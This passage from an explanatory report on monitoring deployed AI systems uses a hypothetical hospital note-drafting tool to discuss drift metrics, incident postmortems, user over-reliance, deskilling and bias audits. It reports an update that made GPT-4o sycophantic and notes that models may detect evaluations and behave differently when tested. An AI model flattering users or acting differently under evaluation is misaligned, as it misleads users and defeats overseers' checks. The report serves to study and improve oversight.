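| Link between inputs and correct answers | A new guideline asks for repeat scans after 6 months instead of 12 | Normal entries, with drafts that follow the old guideline |
| Model | The supplier puts a new model behind the same name | The same name as before |
| Prompts or infrastructure | The vendor shortens the template, or the supplier moves requests to other servers | Perhaps the new template, but probably not the servers |

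The right repair depends on the cause. Restoring an old template helps if the new one caused the errors, but not if a new guideline did.

Abraham and Bucknall cite several studies that observed unannounced changes in commercial models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives an idea of how often they happen. Some providers let customers see the probability that a model gave to each token, and these probabilities can shift before the text does. The researchers requested them every hour for more than four months from 189 endpoints run by 10 providers, and found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints (about 15%). All but three of the changes involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to be more stable because the files are public. When the researchers asked two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, both said they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it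 makes changes regularly. A shift in probabilities is good evidence that something in the service changed, but the answers may have been just as good afterwards.

Prompts can change without approval too. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

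### The population stability index

Many monitoring tools look for drift by comparing the mix of inputs in two periods. A common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all the categories. Suppose the hospital sorts visits into three types and compares spring with autumn:

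| Type of visit | Spring | Autumn | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-up | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Chronic illness | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Visit after a scan | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |

The index is about 0.06. Analysts usually start to worry at 0.1, so this value would not raise an alarm, even though the visits where a missing scan matters most have risen from a fifth of the total to nearly a third.

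The index can also stay at zero while errors double. Suppose the shares remain at 50%, 30% and 20%, and 2% of drafts were wrong for every type of visit in the spring. Then the guideline changes, and 12% of drafts for visits after a scan are now wrong. The overall error rate is

0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%

Every share is the same as before, so every term in the index is zero. The hospital could also apply the index to outputs, such as the share of drafts that recommend a scan within a year. That might reveal a new model, but it would miss the new guideline, because the drafts stay the same even though the correct recommendation has changed.

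The index can also give false alarms. If the shares moved to 30%, 30% and 40%, the index would be 0.24, but if the error rate were 2% for every type of visit, the overall error rate would still be 2%. The index helps show where to look, and somebody then has to check whether the drafts there are right.

### Late, missing and altered outcomes

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin et al., 2025) divides monitoring into two stages. The first tests whether the data have shifted since deployment, and the second tests whether performance has fallen. Only the second needs ground truth, which the paper describes as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

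For NoteAssist, all three apply. A scan missed in March may not matter until a tumour shows up the following year. A clinician can work out the right follow-up sooner by reading the chart, but that takes time. Some patients move away, and the hospital never learns what happened to them.

A system's warnings can also change the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose a hospital's software warns that 100 patients are at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 50 of them would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of those cases. The records now show 20 patients who deteriorated and 80 apparent false alarms, so the warnings look 20% correct when 50% were correct. If doctors respond faster next year and prevent more cases, the software will seem to have got worse. Retraining it on these records would lead it to rate patients who need urgent treatment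 as low risk.

To correct for this, an analyst has to know which patients got treatment because of a warning and estimate what would have happened to them otherwise, but a log of warnings and outcomes doesn't contain either piece of information.

### How many cases it takes to detect a change

Even with prompt and reliable ground truth, the hospital needs a lot of it. Suppose it wants to detect a rise in errors from 2% to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise of this size (the power). With p₁ and p₂ as the two error rates, the number of labelled cases it needs from each period is roughly

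n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

This gives 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 drafts per period. If a clinician needs ten minutes per chart, the work takes 190 hours per period. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 drafts per period.

The hospital needs to check far fewer drafts if it knows which type of visit to sample. In the guideline example, the error rate for visits after a scan rose from 2% to 12%, and the same formula gives only about 100 drafts of that type per period. But the hospital would have to suspect those visits beforehand, and a sample of 100 would contain so few errors that the formula is only approximate.

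### Hospital models that looked stable

Software that predicts patients' risks is easier to study than NoteAssist because a hospital can later compare each prediction with what happened. Researchers often judge such models by their AUROC, the chance that a patient who had the outcome got a higher score than one who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, which followed models in several hospitals, also measured calibration, or how well the predicted risks match the observed rates. If a model gives every patient twice their true risk, the order of the patients doesn't change, so its AUROC stays the same, but its calibration is poor.

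*Validation is not enough* followed clinical AI systems after deployment and found two whose AUROC stayed close to its validation value while their calibration had already shifted. Hospitals often send an alert when a patient's predicted risk crosses a fixed threshold, so such a shift can trigger too many alerts or leave seriously ill patients below the threshold. A monitoring team that looked mainly at AUROC would have found the problem late.

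*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* puts numbers on a similar problem. The researchers trained a model on data from 2016 and 2017 to predict which emergency patients would be admitted, then simulated its use from 2018 to 2023 without retraining:

| Measure | Training data, 2016–2017 | Average, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 |
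| Accuracy | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Average daily error in the number of beds | 0.04 | 7.42 |

By the first two measures the model had improved slightly, while its bed forecasts were off by about seven beds a day. Some of that increase in error would have appeared with any new data, because models tend to fit their training data better than new data. But performance fell mostly between 2020 and 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic, which suggests that changes in patients or hospitals caused much of the decline. Retraining every six months raised the average AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave almost the same result.

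### What AI companies' monitoring missed

AI companies, by their own accounts, can miss changes too, even though they have far more data and engineers than a hospital. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its tests before release generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares the results with the old one. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

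The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI also uses those ratings to judge A/B tests, so the test may have favoured the same agreeable answers that the training had encouraged.

By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. Users received three different configurations in less than a week, all called GPT-4o.

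Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes faults in the infrastructure around its Claude models. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were wrongly sent to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers then raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Two other faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make the software drop the most likely next token.

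Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users had begun to complain in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. Privacy controls slowed the investigation because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, including faulty answers that might have helped explain the problem.

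In spring 2026, the problem was in the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, which it explained to users in the product.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent gradually lost track of why it had made its edits.
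- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. The new instruction caused no drop in the original tests over several weeks, but when Anthropic ran a broader set, one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic says users' reports allowed it to find and fix the problems. Customers who used the models directly through the API were unaffected, so a test of the API would have found nothing wrong.

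Users' complaints do not always lead to a clear cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated reports that Codex, its coding agent, had got worse, although its main product metrics and its employees' own use had shown no immediate decline. Engineers found slightly poorer results on some older hardware, and a bug that made the model switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. More sessions were also running long enough for the software to replace the conversation with a summary, which reduced the quality of the work. Users had also connected more tools to Codex, which changed its inputs. OpenAI found no single large fault behind the complaints.

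The investigation became easier once OpenAI improved its feedback command, because engineers could then trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it.

Drift can also build up over several versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to use goblins in metaphors. Use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but a single "little goblin" in an answer looked harmless. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked colleagues to include the word in their check.

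OpenAI later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The training for that personality had rewarded metaphors with creatures, and the habit had spread to answers that didn't use the personality. This habit did no great harm, but a tendency to recommend one drug slightly too often would be just as hard to notice in a single answer.

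Companies usually publish accounts like these after public complaints, so the accounts leave out faults that monitoring caught early and those that nobody noticed. They therefore can't show how often monitoring works, but they do show that users sometimes notice a decline before a company's tests detect it.

A deployer may learn very little during a fault. On 27 October 2026, the first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected parts of its API but gave no cause. If a hospital's log recorded the model and time for each draft, the hospital could use the notice to set aside the affected drafts for checking.

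### What practitioners find difficult

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-4, describes similar problems reported by people who do this work. It draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It records what participants and researchers consider difficult but does not measure how often each difficulty occurs.

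Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and whether anyone had established a baseline. Without a baseline, the hospital could find that 4% of October's drafts are wrong and still not know whether performance has declined. It also needs to decide in advance how large a change should trigger a review, because staff may otherwise be tempted to explain away each small increase in errors. Rao and colleagues also list the lack of good ground truth and the cost of tracking performance over long periods as difficulties.

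Fragmented logging can also hide drift. When the parts of a system run on different machines, their logs are hard to combine, and communication delays can make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same moment. For NoteAssist, suppose the laboratory starts delivering scan results a few minutes after each visit instead of a few minutes before. The laboratory's log still records every result as delivered, and the vendor's log still records every draft as completed. To discover that the drafts no longer use the results, somebody has to join the two logs and compare the times, which requires the clocks to agree.

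### Probe sets

A probe set is a fixed set of test inputs run repeatedly to see whether a system's behaviour has changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a method that sends the same ordinary prompts to every endpoint and tests whether the distribution of answers has shifted. This is cheaper than repeatedly testing a model in a particular field, such as medicine.

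*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses more sensitive prompts, for which two answers have almost equal probabilities. Even a tiny change in the model can alter how often each answer appears, so the method monitors the answers to these prompts. It needs only the output text, but somebody has to find suitable prompts for each endpoint.

Both methods can show that a model has changed, but not whether NoteAssist's drafts have become worse. To check that, the hospital could build its own probe set from, say, 200 old visits, with identities removed, for which clinicians have agreed on the correct follow-up. It would have to update the answers whenever the guidelines changed. Because the visits stay the same, the set would also miss problems with new kinds of patients.

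Probes detect only the faults they encounter. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, as in Anthropic's case, and the hospital sends 100 independent probes a day, there is about a 45% chance that all of a day's probes miss the fault. The bug in Claude Code appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so single prompts would never have triggered it. Probes should therefore take the same route as real work and include some long or interrupted sessions. After its 2025 faults, Anthropic similarly promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

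Models may also detect a test. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when somebody was evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. The same 200 prompts arriving every midnight would be fairly easy to detect. A hospital could make its probes harder to detect by using real past visits and mixing them with normal requests, but it should still compare the results with a sample of real drafts. If the probe results remain perfect while errors in real drafts increase, the model may have detected the probes, or the patients may have changed.

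### Pinned versions and labelled samples

A deployer can often pin a model by requesting a dated version instead of an alias. This prevents planned replacements from arriving unnoticed and makes later replays more reliable. Pinning protects less against changes in the supplier's servers. In 2025, for example, server faults at Anthropic degraded answers even though the company had not replaced the models.

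Pinning also doesn't keep the model suited to new patients or guidelines. The hospital can estimate in advance how quickly a fixed model will become outdated. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* trained a model on data up to May 2014 and tested it, unchanged, on a series of later dates from May 2015, because Public Health Scotland would also use a fixed model to make repeated predictions.

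Labelled samples give the most direct evidence of drift because clinicians compare real drafts with the right follow-up. The hospital could take a random sample of all visits, add extra cases from groups where a mistake would do the most harm, and calculate the error rates separately. AI readers can help search for suspicious drafts, as they do with agents' transcripts, but clinicians still have to label enough cases to measure how often the AI readers are wrong.

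The clinicians who label the drafts may also change their standards. If they become stricter after a serious incident, the measured error rate will rise even if NoteAssist has not changed. The hospital can check for this by mixing some of April's drafts into October's sample with the dates removed. If clinicians now find more errors in the April drafts than they did the first time, their standards have changed.

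### Parallel runs

Before switching to a new version, the hospital could run both versions on the same visits for a few weeks and show clinicians only the old version's drafts. This comparison requires much less labelling. If both versions recommend the same follow-up for a visit, they are both right or both wrong, so that visit can't contribute to a difference in their error rates. If they disagree on 10% of 1,140 visits, clinicians need to examine only 114. Some disagreements will be due to chance, and errors that both versions make will remain hidden.

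Keeping the old version running on a small sample after the switch also helps identify the cause of later drift. If errors increase in both versions, the likely cause is a change in patients, guidelines or something else the versions share. If errors increase only in the new version, the update is the first thing to investigate. This works only while the supplier keeps the old version available.

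A parallel run can miss problems that develop through use. Nobody acts on the hidden drafts, so the hospital cannot see whether clinicians would correct the new version's mistakes or gradually stop looking for them.

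## Why can users' reliance on a system change without the logs showing it?

NoteAssist could produce drafts of the same quality for a year while clinicians check them less and less. The log might contain only a gradual rise in acceptances, which would also appear if the drafts had improved.

### Justified reliance, over-reliance and deskilling

Reliance is justified when the harm from unchecked errors is small compared with the effort of finding them, so it depends on the stakes as well as on the system's accuracy. If one draft in 1,000 contains an error and a full check takes three minutes, clinicians spend 50 hours checking for each error they find. That is too long for a spelling mistake, but may be worth it for a missed cancer scan.

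*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) points out that research on over-reliance concentrates on people who accept a wrong recommendation (over-reliance) or override a right one (under-reliance). Applying either definition requires knowing which recommendations were right. Both definitions also work better for many decisions than for one, because even a careful clinician will sometimes miss an error.

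Users who rely too little on a good system can miss out on its benefits. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial with written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access may have overridden correct answers, or they may have asked questions that did not produce them.

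Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided, and it can follow from justified reliance. A clinician who sensibly stops writing follow-up plans from scratch may get worse at writing them. This matters when NoteAssist is down or when a draft contains a mistake that only a practised clinician would notice. Reliance that was reasonable in the first year could become over-reliance in the third, because the clinician can no longer catch such mistakes.

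### What logs of use contain

A clinician who trusts a good draft, one who has stopped reading and one who could no longer write the plan unaided all leave the same entry, "accepted unchanged". Other entries help a little:

| In the log | What it may suggest | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More acceptances | Clinicians check less | The drafts have improved |
| Fewer edits | Clinicians have stopped correcting errors | The drafts have improved, or earlier edits only changed the style |
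| Less time on screen | Clinicians skim the drafts | They have learned where the important parts are |
| Approval prompts switched off | Users no longer supervise | They supervise in another way |

The log doesn't show whether anyone read the text, and it leaves out checks made outside the tool. A clinician who phones the laboratory before opening a draft may accept it within two seconds and so look careless in the log. The log also can't show how well people work without the system, because it records only assisted work. People who stop using the system no longer appear in the log.

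People sometimes use AI systems that their organisation does not log. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops described employees who had access to approved AI tools but took some questions to services on their personal accounts. If clinicians did this, a fall in their use of NoteAssist could look like a return to unaided work.

Human factors made up a larger share of the remarks at those workshops than of the literature Rao and colleagues reviewed, which they think may mean researchers have neglected the subject. One participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", the way people's behaviour changes as they use these systems. Others wanted to know who the users were, since the stakes differ between children and doctors, and thought organisations should look more closely at what they can learn from the usage data they already have. Participants expected most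 users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

### Three explanations for the same rise

Suppose clinicians accept 90% of drafts in the first month and 98% in the sixth. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a clinician who checks a draft always judges it correctly, and that clinicians accept every draft they don't check. If p is the system's accuracy and c is the share of drafts that clinicians check, the earlier formula becomes

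acceptance rate = 1 − c(1 − p)

The rise to 98% could then have come from a better model or from less checking. For 1,000 drafts:

| | Month 1 | Month 6, better model | Month 6, less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| Share of drafts checked | All | All | One in five |
| Wrong drafts | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts rejected | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 0 | 0 | 80 |
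| Acceptance rate | 90% | 98% | 98% |

In both versions of month 6, the log contains 980 acceptances and 20 rejections, and every rejection was correct. Many other combinations of accuracy and checking give the same 2% rejection rate, such as a model that is 95% accurate and clinicians who check 40% of its drafts. Collecting more acceptances does not help to tell these combinations apart. The hospital needs evidence from outside the log, either a labelled sample to measure the model's accuracy or seeded errors to measure how often clinicians check its drafts.

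The acceptance rate can also rise when neither the model nor the way anyone checks its drafts has changed. Suppose 100 clinicians each receive the same number of drafts. Eighty of them accept 98%, and the other 20 accept only 58%, so the overall rate is 90%. If those 20 ask to have NoteAssist switched off, the rate becomes 98%. The hospital could detect this from the log by following the same clinicians from month to month instead of pooling everyone. It would still have to find out why the 20 left. They might be unusually fussy, or treat complicated patients for whom the drafts were worse.

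### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

Logs reveal more about reliance when people can supervise a system in more than one way. In early 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval before each action by default. Users could instead let it approve its own actions, and they could interrupt it while it worked. That February, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's public API to examine how people used these options.

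The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to 9%. This would not be expected if users had merely stopped paying attention, as the approval figures alone would suggest.

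Anthropic's researchers therefore interpret the two trends together as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch and step in when it goes wrong. This interpretation is reasonable, and the log supports it because it records both approvals and interruptions. A log of approvals alone would not have shown the second trend.

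The log doesn't show whether the new kind of supervision works as well as the old, because nobody knows how many turns needed an interruption. Suppose 10% of a new user's turns go wrong, and the user catches half of these by interrupting 5% of all turns. If an experienced user sets harder tasks and 30% of turns go wrong, interrupting 9% of all turns catches less than a third of the problems.

Two other explanations could account for part of the pattern. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* acknowledges that, because manual approval was the default, some users may have changed the settings to what they preferred all along. The data on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by February. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start, and people who disliked the agent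 would have stopped using it long before reaching that total.

The study also offers a way to separate changes in users from changes in a model. Among the longest-running sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* notes that the rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause, since one would then expect jumps at the release dates. The hospital could likewise check whether acceptances of NoteAssist's drafts jumped when the vendor installed a new version or rose gradually between versions. A gradual rise would not prove that clinicians had become more trusting, since the vendor may also have made many small improvements.

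Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in its own product, because it has no reliable way to group requests into sessions when customers build agents on its API. If NoteAssist runs on an outside model, the model's supplier probably can't do this analysis, so the vendor or the hospital would have to.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Later figures from the same product make neglect look more likely for one kind of supervision, the approval of permission prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) warned of approval fatigue and reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company may not have measured the two rates in the same way, and either could be appropriate if nearly all the commands were safe.

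The approval rate also covers only the prompts that people still see. By June, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed altogether. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, a much higher share than for commands. Perhaps they read plans more carefully, although people can also reject a sound plan because they want something different.

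To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic had an outside vendor run a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline would be almost impossible to find in an ordinary log. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users go from catching 17% of them to 5%, the overall approval rate rises by about 0.01 percentage points.

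The testers had no project of their own to lose in the test environment, which may have made them less careful than developers usually are, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Testers who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the test to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. Still, at a rate of 13.6%, developers could catch such commands three times as often as the testers did and still miss most of them.

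### What happened when doctors worked without AI

Loss of skill is a separate question, because the testers might have recognised the dangerous command easily if they had read it. The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Doctors judge quality by the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

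Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then, according to The Hospitalist, randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. In a study published in August 2025, researchers compared 1,443 examinations that 19 doctors performed without AI, some before its introduction and some after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him, and suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

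The random assignment began only after the centres had introduced AI, so it cannot rule out other causes of the fall in the detection rate. Anything else that changed at the same time, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, could have lowered the rate. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), gave similar reasons for caution about blaming AI alone. The fall was also larger in centres that had started with higher rates. The researchers took this to mean that even highly skilled doctors can be affected, but centres with unusually good results in one period tend to do worse in the next anyway.

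A Norwegian trial followed the same doctors for longer. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

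| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

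This is weaker evidence against deskilling than it first appears. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was marking polyps. If doctors look around less because they are used to the marks, and recover when the marks disappear for good, the effect may be better described as a habit of over-reliance that carries over to the next patient than as "deskilling".

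A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered three years and found that detection without AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues warn that this result is hard to interpret because doctors can improve with practice over such a long period. That improvement could hide a loss of skill, just as the effects of a heavier workload could be mistaken for one. Sánchez calls the evidence that AI erodes skill a signal, meaning that it is good enough to suggest a hypothesis but not to establish it.

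The colonoscopy results are mainly a reason to measure how well NoteAssist's users perform without it. Spotting a polyp on a screen is quite different from planning a patient's follow-up, so the effect could be larger or smaller with NoteAssist.

### Periods without AI

The hospital could measure unaided skill by switching NoteAssist off for some visits and having independent clinicians judge the follow-up plans. Choosing those visits at random would make them comparable with the rest. As in Poland, this would show how clinicians perform without a tool they are used to, which the hospital needs to know to prepare for an outage. A longer break, as in Norway, would better show whether any loss lasts.

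Either way, the hospital needs a baseline. Notes that clinicians wrote before the rollout can provide one if the hospital kept them, although they reflect the patients and guidelines of that time. Clinicians will also know that the tool is off and may concentrate harder, which would make their unaided work look better than it would on an ordinary day.

Taking the tool away can harm patients too. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI than before they had it, so their patients probably benefited. A hospital could avoid this harm by testing clinicians on old cases instead, but people may take more care in a test than they do with patients at the end of a long day.

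### Randomised access

Giving a system to a random half of a group deals better with changes over time, because those changes affect both halves. Suppose a university gives an AI tutor to a random half of the sections of a course, and final grades in those sections are 0.4 standard deviations lower than in the rest. If grades roughly follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would take an average student down to about the 34th percentile. The tutor's logs could record heavy use without revealing this drop, because they would contain nothing about how the students would have done without the tutor.

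Such a result would not establish over-reliance. Students might have let the tutor do their thinking, or using it might have taken time away from something more useful.

Randomised access works less well when the comparison group can get AI elsewhere. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that gave 400 randomly chosen researchers two months of Claude Code and surveyed them and a control group over six months. None had adopted coding agents before. Of those with access, 34% used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. The trial did not test skill, but such a small gap would make a loss of skill hard to detect in a trial that did. If access changes the habits of only 9 people in 100, and each of them loses 10 points on a test of unaided coding, the two groups' averages will differ by less than one point.

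The trial also shows why it is risky to compare people who chose AI with people who did not. Researchers who had adopted coding agents voluntarily produced more research than those who had not. Researchers given access at random started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers. The voluntary adopters may have been more productive to begin with. A hospital that compared its keenest users of NoteAssist with its most reluctant ones could likewise mistake an existing difference between them for an effect of the tool.

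Researchers can also randomise what the system recommends. Herdağdelen and colleagues asked 50 analysts to evaluate data with an AI coding agent and deliver a policy recommendation. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this, and the agent made the best honest case for its option. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

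In any single analyst's log, this would look like two colleagues agreeing. The influence is visible only across many analysts, because the agent favoured different options for different people. It also falls outside the usual definition of over-reliance, because both options were defensible and nobody had accepted a wrong answer. Even so, the random choice of which option the agent favoured had settled most of the analysis.

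### Interviews and observation

When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions correctly, so poor memory alone does not explain the omission. People can apparently report their decisions accurately and still leave out what influenced them.

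Interviews are therefore a poor way to measure how much people rely on a system, but they can fill other gaps in the log. Clinicians who have stopped using NoteAssist can explain why. Those who still use it can say which parts of a draft they usually skip, or whether they look at the chart first. The hospital can then check those accounts against other records.

Observation depends less on what people notice about themselves. An observer who sits with a few clinicians can see whether they looked carefully at the chart before a two-second acceptance or didn't look at it. Clinicians will probably check more carefully while somebody is watching, so if the observer still sees many drafts accepted unread, the usual number is likely to be higher. A few days of observation would cover only a tiny share of visits, but the hospital could use the results to decide which fast acceptances in its log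 are worth investigating.

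## What have auditors found when they examined AI systems and their records?

The hospital could run most of these checks itself, but patients would have to trust it to report the results accurately. An outside auditor reports to someone else, such as a parliament or the public. Public auditors in New York, Ontario and the Netherlands have examined AI systems, and in all three places they found officials relying on accounts of a system without checking those accounts well, or at all.

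### What New York City's bias audits measure

Local Law 144 bars employers in New York City from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

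The test covers sex, race and ethnicity. If a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that it selects, called the selection rate, and then an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 60 of 200 White applicants and 42 of 200 Black applicants, the rates are 30% and 21%, and the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing the figure, although federal discrimination law still applies.

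If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, argue that the law's measures don't reflect how employers use the tools. For example, 100 men and 100 women might apply, with 50 of each scoring above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a third of a man's.

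Both versions of the ratio can be calculated without knowing which applicants would have done the job well. A tool that picked applicants at random would usually get a ratio close to 1.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

In the autumn of 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched employers' websites as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of 391 employers had published a bias audit and 13 had published a notice to candidates.

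The other 95% had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, for instance because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Two companies could use identical software and the law might cover only one. Each company decides for itself whether it is covered. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private.

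Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count only the employers that comply. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

The published results also looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Employers had a reason to withhold bad results, because a low ratio could help somebody sue them for discrimination. One employer had already taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

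### What 116 published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues examined a larger sample of 116 bias audits, which were all they could find up to early November 2024. In 53% of these, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier result, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to include the audit in the 53%.

Many of the ratios were uncertain, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To estimate the effect, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible selection rates for each group. If the tool selected S of a group's A known applicants, and x further applicants are of unknown race or sex, then

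S / (A + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (S + x) / (A + x)

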